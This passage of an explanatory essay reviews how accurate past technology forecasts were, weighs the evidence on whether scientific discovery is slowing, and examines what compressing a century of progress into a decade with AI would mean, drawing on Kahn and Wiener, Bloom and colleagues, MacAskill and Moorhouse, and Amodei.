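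Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, collected many predictions that Americans made in those fifty years and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts in a technology did no better at predicting it than anyone else. Wise found no significant difference in failure rate between predictions of change and predictions that things would stay the same, which suggests that people were not generally too conservative. He also found that people were worse at predicting the effects of a technology than the technology itself. For example, someone in 1900 who foresaw that most families would own a car could easily have missed the suburbs and shopping centres that followed.

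#### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The most thoroughly graded list of forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. It named a hundred technical innovations that were "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts graded each one on a five-point scale that ran from "Bingo" through "Not Yet" to "What were they thinking?" *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45 percent counted as accurate. The futurist Andy Hines, who had expected a higher score, graded the list again himself and found that 49 percent had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25 percent had come close.

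These are the forecasts that the panel rated best and worst:

| Best | Worst |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication worldwide, perhaps by satellite, laser and "light pipes" | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Widespread use of computers in business | Human hibernation for hours or days |
| Television direct from satellites to homes | Nuclear explosives for mining, excavation and power |
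| Many uses for lasers | Cheap, fairly effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles |

Albright also sorted the hundred forecasts into nine fields. About 80 percent of those in computers and communication were right. At most 50 percent were right in each of the other eight fields, which were infrastructure and transport, health, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, the environment, and lifestyle.

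Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the hundred estimates. That could have meant only that they thought most of the items had a good chance, but Muehlhauser found evidence in the same chapter that they meant something stronger. After the hundred, they listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of five to one, or about 83 percent, so they must have thought each of the hundred had a better chance than that. If so, they expected at least 83 successes and got about 45.

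A score of 45 percent is still hard to judge, as Muehlhauser points out, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely each of the hundred predictions was to come true. The use of computers in business was a safe prediction, while hibernation was an unlikely one. A forecaster can score higher by choosing safer predictions.

In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay draws a broader lesson from the same book. He observes that if in 1966 you had projected forward the historical pace of progress in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living, you would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the one large exception. Kahn and Wiener expected too much because they extrapolated from a fast recent past, whereas according to Step 1, people today expect too little because they extrapolate from a slow one. The method is the same in both cases,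 and the direction of the error depends on whether progress then speeds up or slows down.

### Which fields people get wrong

In the 1960s many people expected bases on the Moon. In September 1969, two months after the first landing, a group led by US Vice President Spiro Agnew proposed a space station, a lunar base and a crewed flight to Mars in the 1980s. Astronauts last walked on the Moon in December 1972. Fusion power, which Bhabha forecast in 1955, is also still not commercially available.

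Flying cars failed in a different way, because engineers did build them. In 1940 Henry Ford promised that a combined aeroplane and motor car was coming, and in 1949 an American engineer, Moulton Taylor, flew one called the Aerocar. Only about six were made. It was expensive, and a vehicle that has to be both a car and a plane is not very good as either. Kay makes a similar point about automated grocery shops, which were technically feasible in 1998 but people didn't want them.

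The underestimates are just as large. In the early 1980s the consultants McKinsey told AT&T that Americans would be using about 900,000 mobile phones by 2000, and the actual number was over 100 million. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko accepts the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but gives wireless telephones and computers as exceptions. Solar power is a more recent exception. In 2022 Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford looked at nearly 3,000 projections of the cost of solar power between 2010 and 2020. The projected fall averaged 2.6 percent a year and never exceeded 6 percent, but the actual fall was 15 percent a year.

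Forecasters can overestimate some technologies and underestimate others within the same industry. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) reviewed five decades of American forecasts and found that the integration technologies of the 1980s, which linked the separate parts of a factory, fell short of expectations. In the 1990s, manufacturers adopted the internet far faster than forecasters had expected.

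Albright's explanation is that computing in 1967 was already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful, so anyone who followed the trends could see where they led. He advises forecasters to look for similar trends elsewhere. Solar power fits this well, because its cost had been falling for decades before 2010 and most of the projections assumed that the fall would slow. But trends also stop, and somebody who followed Albright's advice in 1967 would have been right about computers but badly wrong about passenger planes. The speed record for aircraft rose from about 30 miles an hour in the first years of flight to 2,193 in 1976, and no crewed jet has beaten it since.

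Most of the underestimated technologies are small, mass-produced products, such as chips, phones and solar panels. Their makers can try a new version every year and sell it to people who already own the old one. The overestimated ones, such as moon bases and fusion reactors, are huge, and each attempt takes years and costs billions. This difference looks like a better guide to which way forecasts err than any general rule that people expect too little. But the pattern was found in hindsight, and genetic engineering doesn't fit neatly on either side.

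### How strictly to grade

Karnofsky's case about AI depends on some forecasts that look decades ahead, so he needed to know whether such forecasts are useful. In 2022 he paid researchers to score the predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov did best and Heinlein worst. Karnofsky judged the overall record fine, meaning that it gave no reason to dismiss long-range forecasting altogether.

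The software engineer Dan Luu replied with a much harsher review of well-known futurists, finding that few got more than about a tenth of their predictions right. Luu thought the people who predicted well knew a particular field in detail, while those who did badly applied one big idea, such as exponential progress, to everything. This explanation is plausible, but it conflicts with Wise's finding that experts on a technology had no advantage.

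Part of the disagreement comes from how predictions are graded. According to Hines, Kurzweil rated 78 percent of his own predictions as dead on. Volunteers organised by Stuart Armstrong graded Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 and put the figure at a little over 40 percent. Luu gave him less than 10 percent. A prediction that people will mostly dictate documents instead of typing them could pass or fail depending on whether the grader checks if dictation software exists or if people use it.

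Armstrong's volunteers judged only about a quarter of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, made at the same time, to be true or nearly true. Accuracy here fell by almost half when the horizon doubled from ten years to twenty. These scores are the closest available measurement of how far ahead people can foresee, which the earlier examples assumed to be 20 years of progress, but they don't give a single figure. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts of computing were still mostly right after 33 years, while half or more of their forecasts in other fields had failed by then. If the next 33 years of progress took only 3.3 calendar years, a list as good as theirs would be about half wrong by the spring of 2030.

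### Forecasts of AI

AI researchers have a long history of promising too much. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, but hospitals are still hiring them.

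Since about 2021 forecasters have instead underestimated how fast AI would improve. That year the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH. The forecasters expected the best system to solve about 13 percent of the problems by June 2022, but it solved 50 percent.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a larger tournament on long-term risks with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters," people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. One question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts on AI gave 8.6 percent. The median superforecaster expected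 it in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Events with a 2.3 percent chance sometimes happen, so one miss proves little. But the participants also forecast AI's mid-2025 scores on MATH and two other tests. The superforecasters gave the actual scores chances of about 9, 7 and 20 percent, and the experts gave them 21, 25 and 44 percent. The four misses are less damning than they look because they all reflect a single surprise, the unexpectedly fast progress of large language models.

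The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable power to be cheaper than it is, and more machines to be removing carbon dioxide from the air. The tournament therefore doesn't show that careful forecasters are too cautious in general, because they underestimated AI but overestimated large industrial plant, much as Kay found for 1967.

The mistake about the Olympiad was also purely one of timing. Everyone who answered the question understood what a gold medal for AI would be, and most thought it would happen eventually, but they expected too little from the next three years. This error supports the claim that people can underestimate the size of a change, but not the claim that they can't foresee what the change will be.

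Forecasters still expect the most demanding milestones to be decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters again in April and May 2026 and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The milestone was AI that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Because the milestone covers every such occupation, AI could outdo nearly all scientists long before reaching it, so these dates are consistent with a great acceleration of research in the 2030s.

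In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked about something closer to step 4 in two surveys, published that October as *The AI expectations gap*. Of the Anthropic staff who responded, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about how far it would advance in the next few years.

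If the staff are right, this is the sort of gap we should expect from step 1. They work with models the public hasn't seen, and they have watched the last several years of progress up close. But people who expect great things from AI are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and its staff have a financial interest in its success. Kahn and Wiener's institute was also full of well-informed people who had lived through a period of fast progress. Most respondents will see who was right when the 2030 deadline arrives, provided they can agree on what counts as a Nobel-level discovery.

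## Whether discovery has been slowing

If scientific progress has been slowing, people who expect little from it may be right. Whether it has slowed depends on how you measure the pace. Researchers have mostly used productivity growth, output per researcher, citation patterns and scientists' opinions of past discoveries, and each leaves out something important.

### Gordon's special century

Economists' usual measure of technological progress is *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. If a country's output grows by 3 percent in a year, and additional workers and machines account for 2 percentage points of that, total factor productivity has grown by about 1 percent. Discoveries don't affect the measure until somebody puts them to economic use, so the discovery of the double helix in 1953 added nothing to it that year. Free services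 such as online encyclopedias hardly affect it. Total factor productivity can also grow without new discoveries, such as when workers move from badly run firms to better ones.

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon estimated that American total factor productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, but by only 0.6 percent from 1970 to 1994. Growth recovered to about 1 percent for a decade while businesses adopted the internet, then fell to 0.4 percent. Gordon considers the recovery a brief interruption of the slowdown.

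Gordon argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 transformed daily life more than the decades since. In 1870 most American households carried in water by hand and used candles or oil lamps for light. By 1970 nearly all of them had running water, a flush toilet, electric light and a refrigerator, and a person from that year would find most of a modern kitchen familiar. Gordon thinks rapid progress since then has mostly been in entertainment, communication and computing. Many of the earlier gains, such as getting running water, can happen only once. Life expectancy in the United States fits his account, since it rose by about 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the twentieth century and by 1.8 years per decade after 1950, according to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017).

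Gordon once asked readers to choose between giving up everything invented since 2002 and giving up running water and indoor toilets. Few people would give up running water and toilets, but the choice isn't a fair test of whether progress has slowed, because it compares ten years of inventions with some of the best of the previous century.

People who doubt that discovery has slowed usually point to biology. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby with a gene-editing therapy designed for his particular mutation in about six months. In 2020 the first volunteer received an mRNA vaccine against the coronavirus about two months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and regulators authorised such vaccines that December. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had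 taken about four years. Healthy people see little of this progress, so it is less noticeable than household improvements such as a new bathroom.

This reply shows that biologists can do far more than they could in 1970, but not that their new abilities have yet helped people as much as sewers and antibiotics did. American life expectancy was about 79 in 2024, almost the same as ten years earlier, though drug overdoses and obesity explain part of that. Gordon seems right about daily life so far, but new biology may still change it a great deal as more treatments come into use.

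### What it costs to keep up the pace

Output per researcher is hard to measure because papers are a poor unit of output. Scientists have published about two papers per author a year for a century, but they could have done so by writing up smaller and smaller findings. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured growth instead, starting from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

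"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers. If a technology improves by a steady 2 percent a year while the number of researchers working on it rises from 100 to 400, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of what it was.

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. In the published version of the study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that keeping it going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Depending on which companies' research they included, and how much of it, the industry-wide figure ranged from 8 to 26. The 2017 version gives these results for other fields:

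| Field | Period | Research effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn seed | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 |
| Wheat seed | 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 |
| Cancer | 1975–2006 | 14 | 5 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 |

For cancer and heart disease, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by the number of publications on clinical trials, and output by years of life saved. Each such publication on cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Research productivity for cancer had risen until the mid-1980s, however, so ideas can become easier to find before they become harder. Cotton is a more complete exception, because its research productivity rose over time when they counted research on pesticides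 and herbicides as well as seeds.

These results show that progress now takes more research effort, but not that it has slowed. In the whole economy, productivity growth fell by less than half, and most of the 41-fold decline comes from the rise in effort. The 41-fold estimate is the roughest in the table, because the spending data behind it include software, books, music and films but leave out research done abroad.

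The results also depend on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define one as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, and they say a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Doubling the number of transistors on a chip meant adding about 2,300 to Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, but about 5 billion to the largest processors by 2014. Measured in transistors added, output per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold. Nobody knows whether percentage growth, which is a sensible measure for living standards, is also the right one for knowledge.

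### Disruption in papers and patents

A way of measuring progress without using economic output is to look at how later researchers cite a discovery. When a paper makes older work obsolete, later authors should cite it without citing the older work. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, applied this idea to 25 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their index uses the later papers that appear within five years:

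CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the new paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1, for a paper that consolidates earlier work, to 1, for a paper that completely displaces it.

If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite it along with its references, and two cite only the references, the new paper scores (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. Watson and Crick's paper on the double helix scored 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, on calculating how electrons behave in matter, scored −0.22 because it built on theorems that later authors kept citing. Kohn won a Nobel Prize for this line of work, so a low score doesn't mean a paper is unimportant.

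Between 1945 and 2010 the average disruption score fell from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. For drug and medical patents it fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. In titles, verbs such as "produce" and "make" gave way to "improve" and "enhance". But Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant while the amount of more ordinary work grew.

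#### Missing references

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced most of the fall to gaps in the databases. If a database is missing the reference list of the new paper in the example above, the two papers that cite both the new paper and its references appear to cite only the new paper, and the two that cite only its references are no longer counted. The score rises from 0.4 to 8/8 = 1.

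About 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents in the original study had this perfect score. A bug in the plotting software left them out of the charts of score distributions, though they still counted towards the averages. Holst and colleagues checked the originals of 100 papers and 100 patents with perfect scores and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. Such entries had become less common over time. Without the perfect scores, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

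On 12 August 2026, almost three years after receiving this critique, *Nature* published it with a reply from Park's team. The published title was softer, saying that errors in the data "can partially drive" the decline. Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where Holst works, nonetheless announced that nearly all of the decline disappears after correction. It added that this doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

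Park, Leahey and Funk pointed out in an earlier version of the reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), that the critics' main dataset contained millions of editorials, obituaries and other items that normally have no references, including 456 *For Dummies* guides. When they applied the critics' statistical correction to their own original data, they still found that the average score for papers fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. INSEAD, Park's business school, describes the drop as equal to the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate.

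The remaining decline is only about a fifth of the falls of 0.36 and 0.48 in the original averages, although the comparison is rough because the correction also adjusts for other changes in how scientists cite. Park's team and the critics therefore both seem to be partly right, since some decline remains but most of the original fall was an error. INSEAD's comparison with Nobel laureates also shows only a small difference. Nobel-winning papers score 0.131 on average and ordinary papers 0.040, on a scale from −1 to 1.

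#### Longer reference lists

Scores can also fall because scientists cite more papers than they used to. Suppose ten more papers cite one of the old references in the example but not the new paper. The new paper's score drops from 0.4 to (6 − 2)/20 = 0.2, although the paper itself has not changed. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, report that the average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. After adjusting for such changes, they found a very slight rise in disruption from 2005 to 2015.

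*The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* (2025) replies that the length of a paper's reference list makes no difference to its disruption score once you account for how often others cite the most cited paper on the list. But the most cited papers also collect more citations as the literature grows, so this doesn't fully remove the problem.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 105 studies, a large majority of which reported a decline. A few of the studies did not use citation data. One analysed the text of American patents and found that by 2010 their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak. Others compared successive car models or Japanese woodblock prints. But the 105 studies are far from independent, because many use the same few databases and versions of the same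 index. Park, Leahey and Funk are also co-authors of the review.

However, one study in the collection found that papers on AI became more disruptive after 2014. In *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023) restored patent citations that the original study had omitted and found that the number of highly disruptive patents had risen since 1980, especially in information technology.

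Even a perfectly measured index would count displacement, which isn't the same as progress. Newig, Rose and colleagues argue in *Rethinking scientific progress in the social sciences* (2026) that science mostly advances by adding to earlier work, and that a high score may only mean that a field has split into groups that don't read each other. Rock-Torcivia reports in *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption* (2026) that the index can also miss discoveries that two teams make at the same time. If the teams cite each other, later authors will often cite both, and each paper can look like an extension of the other.

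### Asking scientists

In *Science is getting less bang for its buck*, Collison and Nielsen (2018) asked physicists, chemists and life scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields and say which was more important. Physicists favoured the discoveries of the 1910s to the 1930s, the period of general relativity and quantum mechanics, and rated those of later decades lower. Scientists in chemistry and medicine rated discoveries from the second half of the twentieth century above those from the first, but with no clear trend within the second half.

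A level trend can still be a sign that discovery is getting harder. Matt Clancy explains in *Science is getting harder* that the number of scientists and papers grew greatly between 1950 and 1980, so the prizewinners came from a much larger pool. If good discoveries had stayed as easy to make, the best of them should have looked better than before.

The survey stops at the end of the 1980s because the Nobel committees had recognised too little later work for a fair comparison. Until the 1970s, about 90 percent of prize-winning papers were less than twenty years old, but by 2015 the figure was closer to half. The committees may be working through a backlog, or they may find recent discoveries less impressive. Older discoveries also have an advantage because scientists learned about them as students and have had decades to see what they led to.

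Clancy describes another measure, which doesn't depend on scientists' opinions. The information scientist Staša Milojević counted the different topics in every 10,000 topic phrases taken from paper titles. The number rose for most of the twentieth century, levelled off after the 1970s and has recently fallen slightly. That suggests researchers are moving into new topics more slowly, though new topics can be trivial and great discoveries may remain in old ones, such as gravity.

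### Three explanations

Researchers may have used up the easier ideas. Horgan believes something like this about pure science. A milder version is that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Inventors now file their first patents at a later age and work in larger teams. Park and colleagues doubt that easy ideas have run out, because disruption fell at a similar rate in every field, and different fields would be unlikely to run out of them at the same time. If missing references affected every field, however, that would also make the declines look alike, which would weaken their argument.

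Alternatively, institutions may have got worse. Wu and colleagues list studies in which researchers blame larger teams, an ageing workforce and peer reviewers who reject unorthodox work, and Stanford worried about similar pressures. But chip makers and seed companies don't depend on journal referees, and they lose money when a competitor gets ahead. Research productivity fell steeply in those industries too, so academic institutions can't be the whole explanation.

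Researchers may also be spread across more products. Suppose an economy has ten products, each with ten researchers who improve it by 2 percent a year. If it later has a hundred products, each still with ten researchers and 2 percent annual improvement, the number of researchers has risen tenfold and growth hasn't changed, although nobody has become less productive. Bloom and his co-authors tested this by looking at individual products, such as corn and computer chips, and found large declines in research productivity there as well.

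Some of the apparent decline within fields may be a move towards work that connects them. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, found that papers have become less likely to serve as foundations for their own fields, while the average share of citations that use a paper as a general tool or as background rose from 0.16 in 1991 to 0.36 in 2023. That share had been 0.34 in 1950, though, so the recent rise mostly reversed an earlier fall.

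These explanations lead to different predictions about a sudden increase in research effort. Suppose effort rises tenfold overnight and then stays there.

If easy ideas are running out, the pace rises tenfold at first and then falls. In the main estimate for Moore's law, research productivity halves with about every 10.3 years' worth of progress at the old pace. The industry would make that much progress in about 18 months, and its pace would then be only five times the old one. After a decade it would have made about 30 years' worth of progress instead of 100. If effort had stayed at its original level, it would have made nearly 8. To make a century's worth of progress in the decade, it would need about 1,200 times the original effort. These figures leave out waste from duplicated research, which would probably be worst after a sudden expansion.

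If institutions are the problem, the effect of adding researchers depends on where they work. Adding them to the existing system may achieve little, because a new paper is less likely to ever become one of the most cited as its field grows. If the new researchers could avoid the habits that hold science back, the pace of discovery might increase more than tenfold.

If effort is merely being spread across more fields, ten times as many researchers in every existing field would make each one advance ten times as fast. If the added researchers instead opened up ten times as many fields, people would see a far greater variety of new things, but no field would advance faster than before.

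The evidence from chips, crops and medicine best fits the explanation that the easier ideas have been used up. The evidence for science as a whole is less clear, partly because much of it comes from a disputed index.

### Kurzweil's law

If the pace of progress had doubled every ten years, as Kurzweil claimed, it would have risen 128-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Over that period, growth in American total factor productivity fell by almost half, even though research effort rose 23-fold. In computing, Kurzweil's best example, the number of transistors on a chip has grown at a fairly steady 35 percent a year since 1971, but companies needed 18 times as many researchers to maintain that rate.

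Kurzweil could reply that a steady percentage growth rate is already acceleration in his sense, since each doubling adds more computing power than all the earlier ones combined. That is true of transistors, but it is hard to apply to science or daily life, which have no agreed unit to count. He also expected people to put more resources into a technology as it became more useful, which would speed up growth further. Chips did get the extra resources, but these only kept the growth rate from falling.

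These results are strong evidence against the idea that technology speeds up by itself. They are weaker evidence about AI, because they come from a period when research effort grew gradually, by about 4.3 percent a year across the American economy. Nobody has seen what happens when research effort rises several hundredfold in a few years. Some causes of the slowdown might also affect AI less. Every new scientist must spend years learning what earlier ones knew, but a company can copy a trained AI system as many times as its computers allow.

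The data are still useful for estimating how much effort AI would have to supply. Research productivity for the whole economy has fallen by about 5.1 percent a year. At that rate, by the earlier calculation, a century of progress in a decade would take about 320 times the original effort, compared with 1,200 times for chips. Both figures assume that research productivity would keep falling with each year's worth of progress as it did in the past, and that experiments and factories could keep up.

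## A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a century of progress in a decade by imagining that everything that happened from 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925.

To find an event's new date, take the number of years between the start of 1925 and the real event, and divide by ten. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969, about 44.5 years after the start of 1925, so the landing moves to

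1925 + 44.5/10 = 1929.45,

or the middle of June 1929. Events also get shorter. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, which becomes 13 × 24/10, or about 31 hours.

| Event | Real date | Compressed date |
|---|---|---|
| First nonstop flight across the Pacific | October 1931 | September 1925 |
| Discovery of nuclear fission | December 1938 | May 1926 |
| Start of the Manhattan Project | August 1942 | October 1926 |
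| First test of an atomic bomb | July 1945 | January 1927 |
| Cuban missile crisis | October 1962 | October 1928 |
| First Moon landing | July 1969 | June 1929 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century compressed into a decade, with about 200 days between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test. The real interval was about 2,400 days, so a tenth of it would be 240, but the difference doesn't affect their argument. They also compress political events, so the Second World War lasts about seven months and thirty former colonies become independent states within a year.

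### What stays slow

If literally everything had sped up tenfold, history would have taken the same course. Kennedy and Khrushchev would have had 31 hours to settle the missile crisis, but they would have thought, talked and slept ten times faster and reached the same decisions. Nobody would have noticed the change, because clocks would have run faster too. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that whether such a speed-up would make any meaningful difference is a philosophical question.

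Faster technological progress is dangerous when people can't make decisions any faster. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the negotiations over Cuba and later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course. The president and most of his advisers at first favoured an air strike on the missiles, and he announced a naval blockade instead only after six days. If a century of events were compressed into ten years, those six days would shrink to about 14 hours.

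MacAskill and Moorhouse also reverse the comparison. They leave the inventions at their real dates and imagine that from 1925 to 2025 everyone was awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day, a tenth of a waking day of 16 hours and 40 minutes. This version is closer to what AI might do. People could hardly have developed the transistor on schedule in 100 minutes a day, so someone else would have to do the research while they tried to keep up with the results. The first version also speeds up things that no researcher could hurry. In a seven-month world war, a convoy that actually took two weeks to cross the Atlantic would have to cross in about a day and a half.

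Many institutions have fixed schedules. In 2020 advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration met to consider Pfizer's coronavirus vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that one reason for the delay was a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. At a compression factor of ten, science would make 150 days of progress during those 15 days. Military planning involves much longer periods. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that America's new land-based missiles, F-35 fighters and Columbia-class submarines may serve until late in this century, and that planners design such weapons around an estimate of how science will advance over that whole time. At the same compression factor, a submarine designed for forty years of progress could face all of it in its first four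 years at sea.

AI advisers could help people decide faster, but MacAskill expects companies to use them sooner than governments, which worry more about data privacy, procurement and legitimacy. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether Congress could sit around the clock, but MacAskill doubted that this would be nearly enough. Three eight-hour shifts would at most triple its working hours, but it would need ten times as many.

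Some sciences would speed up more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress where researchers must wait for experiments. For example, an ideal trial of how childhood diet affects lifespan would take about 70 years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar imbalance, in which AI solves old mathematical puzzles and finds new materials while messier fields advance slowly. It also suggests that the costs of adjusting to new technology may rise with the speed of change.

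### Other versions of the comparison

#### Kurzweil's 20,000 years

Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years for the twenty-first century comes from continuing his count to 2100, with the pace doubling every decade from its level in 2000:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress.

Counting back from 2000 in the same way, the whole twentieth century comes to 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), or about 20 years. *Reinventing humanity* uses this figure, while Kurzweil put it at 25 in 2001. A "century of progress" in Kurzweil's sense is therefore four or five times what people achieved in the twentieth century, so he is claiming much more than MacAskill and Moorhouse do when they use the same words.

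In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil predicted four times the progress of the twentieth century within 25 years. That period is nearly over. Since 2001 people have gained smartphones, gene editing and very capable AI. But the twentieth century produced aircraft, antibiotics, nuclear power and computers, and few people would say that the last 25 years brought four times as much progress.

Kurzweil supports his law with a chart of milestones that runs from the first living cells to modern inventions. *Machines of Loving Grace*, the critical chapter on him, argues that the chart shows a countdown to the present rather than an exponential trend. People who draw up such lists usually include more events from the recent past than from the distant past. If the milestones fall a billion years ago, then a hundred million, then ten million and so on, the gaps between them shrink in proportion and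 the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's logarithmic scales. Someone drawing up a list in 1800 could have produced a similar line ending in that year.

#### Urban's visitor from 1750

The blogger Tim Urban popularised Kurzweil's idea in an essay that Gizmodo republished. He imagines bringing a man from 1750 to 2015, and thinks the man might die of shock at the cars, phones and live broadcasts. To have the same effect on someone brought to 1750, the man would have to fetch a person from about 12,000 BC, before there were cities, because a person from 1500 would be surprised but would survive. The person from 12,000 BC would in turn have to go back more than 100,000 years to find someone. Urban calls the amount of change it takes to kill a visitor a "Die Progress Unit", and suggests that the next one might take only a couple of decades.

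Something a little like this happened in 1911, when a man known as Ishi, the last of the Yahi people, walked into Oroville, California, after a life of hunting and gathering. He had seen settlers and trains from hiding but had never lived among them. Anthropologists took him to San Francisco, where he worked in a museum and rode the trams. His friends reported that the crowds impressed him more than the tall buildings. He died of tuberculosis in 1916. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that people cope with strange technology better than Urban imagines.

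Urban's unit also depends on what a visitor notices. Someone walking down the street would see cars but not general relativity, so the unit mostly measures how far inventions have spread.

#### Amodei's compressed century

In a hopeful October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies. He guessed that within five to ten years of its arrival, biologists would make the progress that would otherwise take 50 to 100 years. He called this the "compressed 21st century".

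Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. He believes AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, because they seem to depend more on talent than on long experiments. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

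He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both 1,000 years in ten and 100 in one are a hundredfold speed-up, but he judges them differently because some experiments have to follow one another. If a treatment needs five year-long experiments in a row, no amount of intelligence will deliver it in the first year, but a thousand such treatments could all be ready in the fifth.

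Amodei extends past trends to estimate what the compressed century might contain. He says cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. After a century at that pace, the death rate would be about 13 percent of today's (0.98^100). He thinks a fall of 95 percent or more is possible, which goes beyond the trend. The result also depends on the annual decline assumed. The American death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, or a little over 1 percent a year, which over a century would leave more than a quarter of today's rate. Amodei also guesses that lifespans will double to about 150, as life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. He admits that nobody could be sure of this within the decade, since nobody would have had time to live that long.

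Some readers thought Amodei was too cautious. In the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter objected that he seems to assume AI will stop improving once it is a bit smarter than the smartest people. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) defends a limit of about a tenfold speedup by assuming that 90 percent of scientific work is routine and that the other 10 percent consists of insights that must come one after another. Science would reach that limit only if the routine work became instant. If AI made the routine work ten times faster, science would speed up by a factor of 1/(0.1 + 0.9/10), or about 5.3. Biologists would then make 50 years of progress in about nine and a half years, which is at the slow end of Amodei's range. But the 90 percent figure is an assumption, and AI might also produce the insights faster.

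#### Bostrom's telescope

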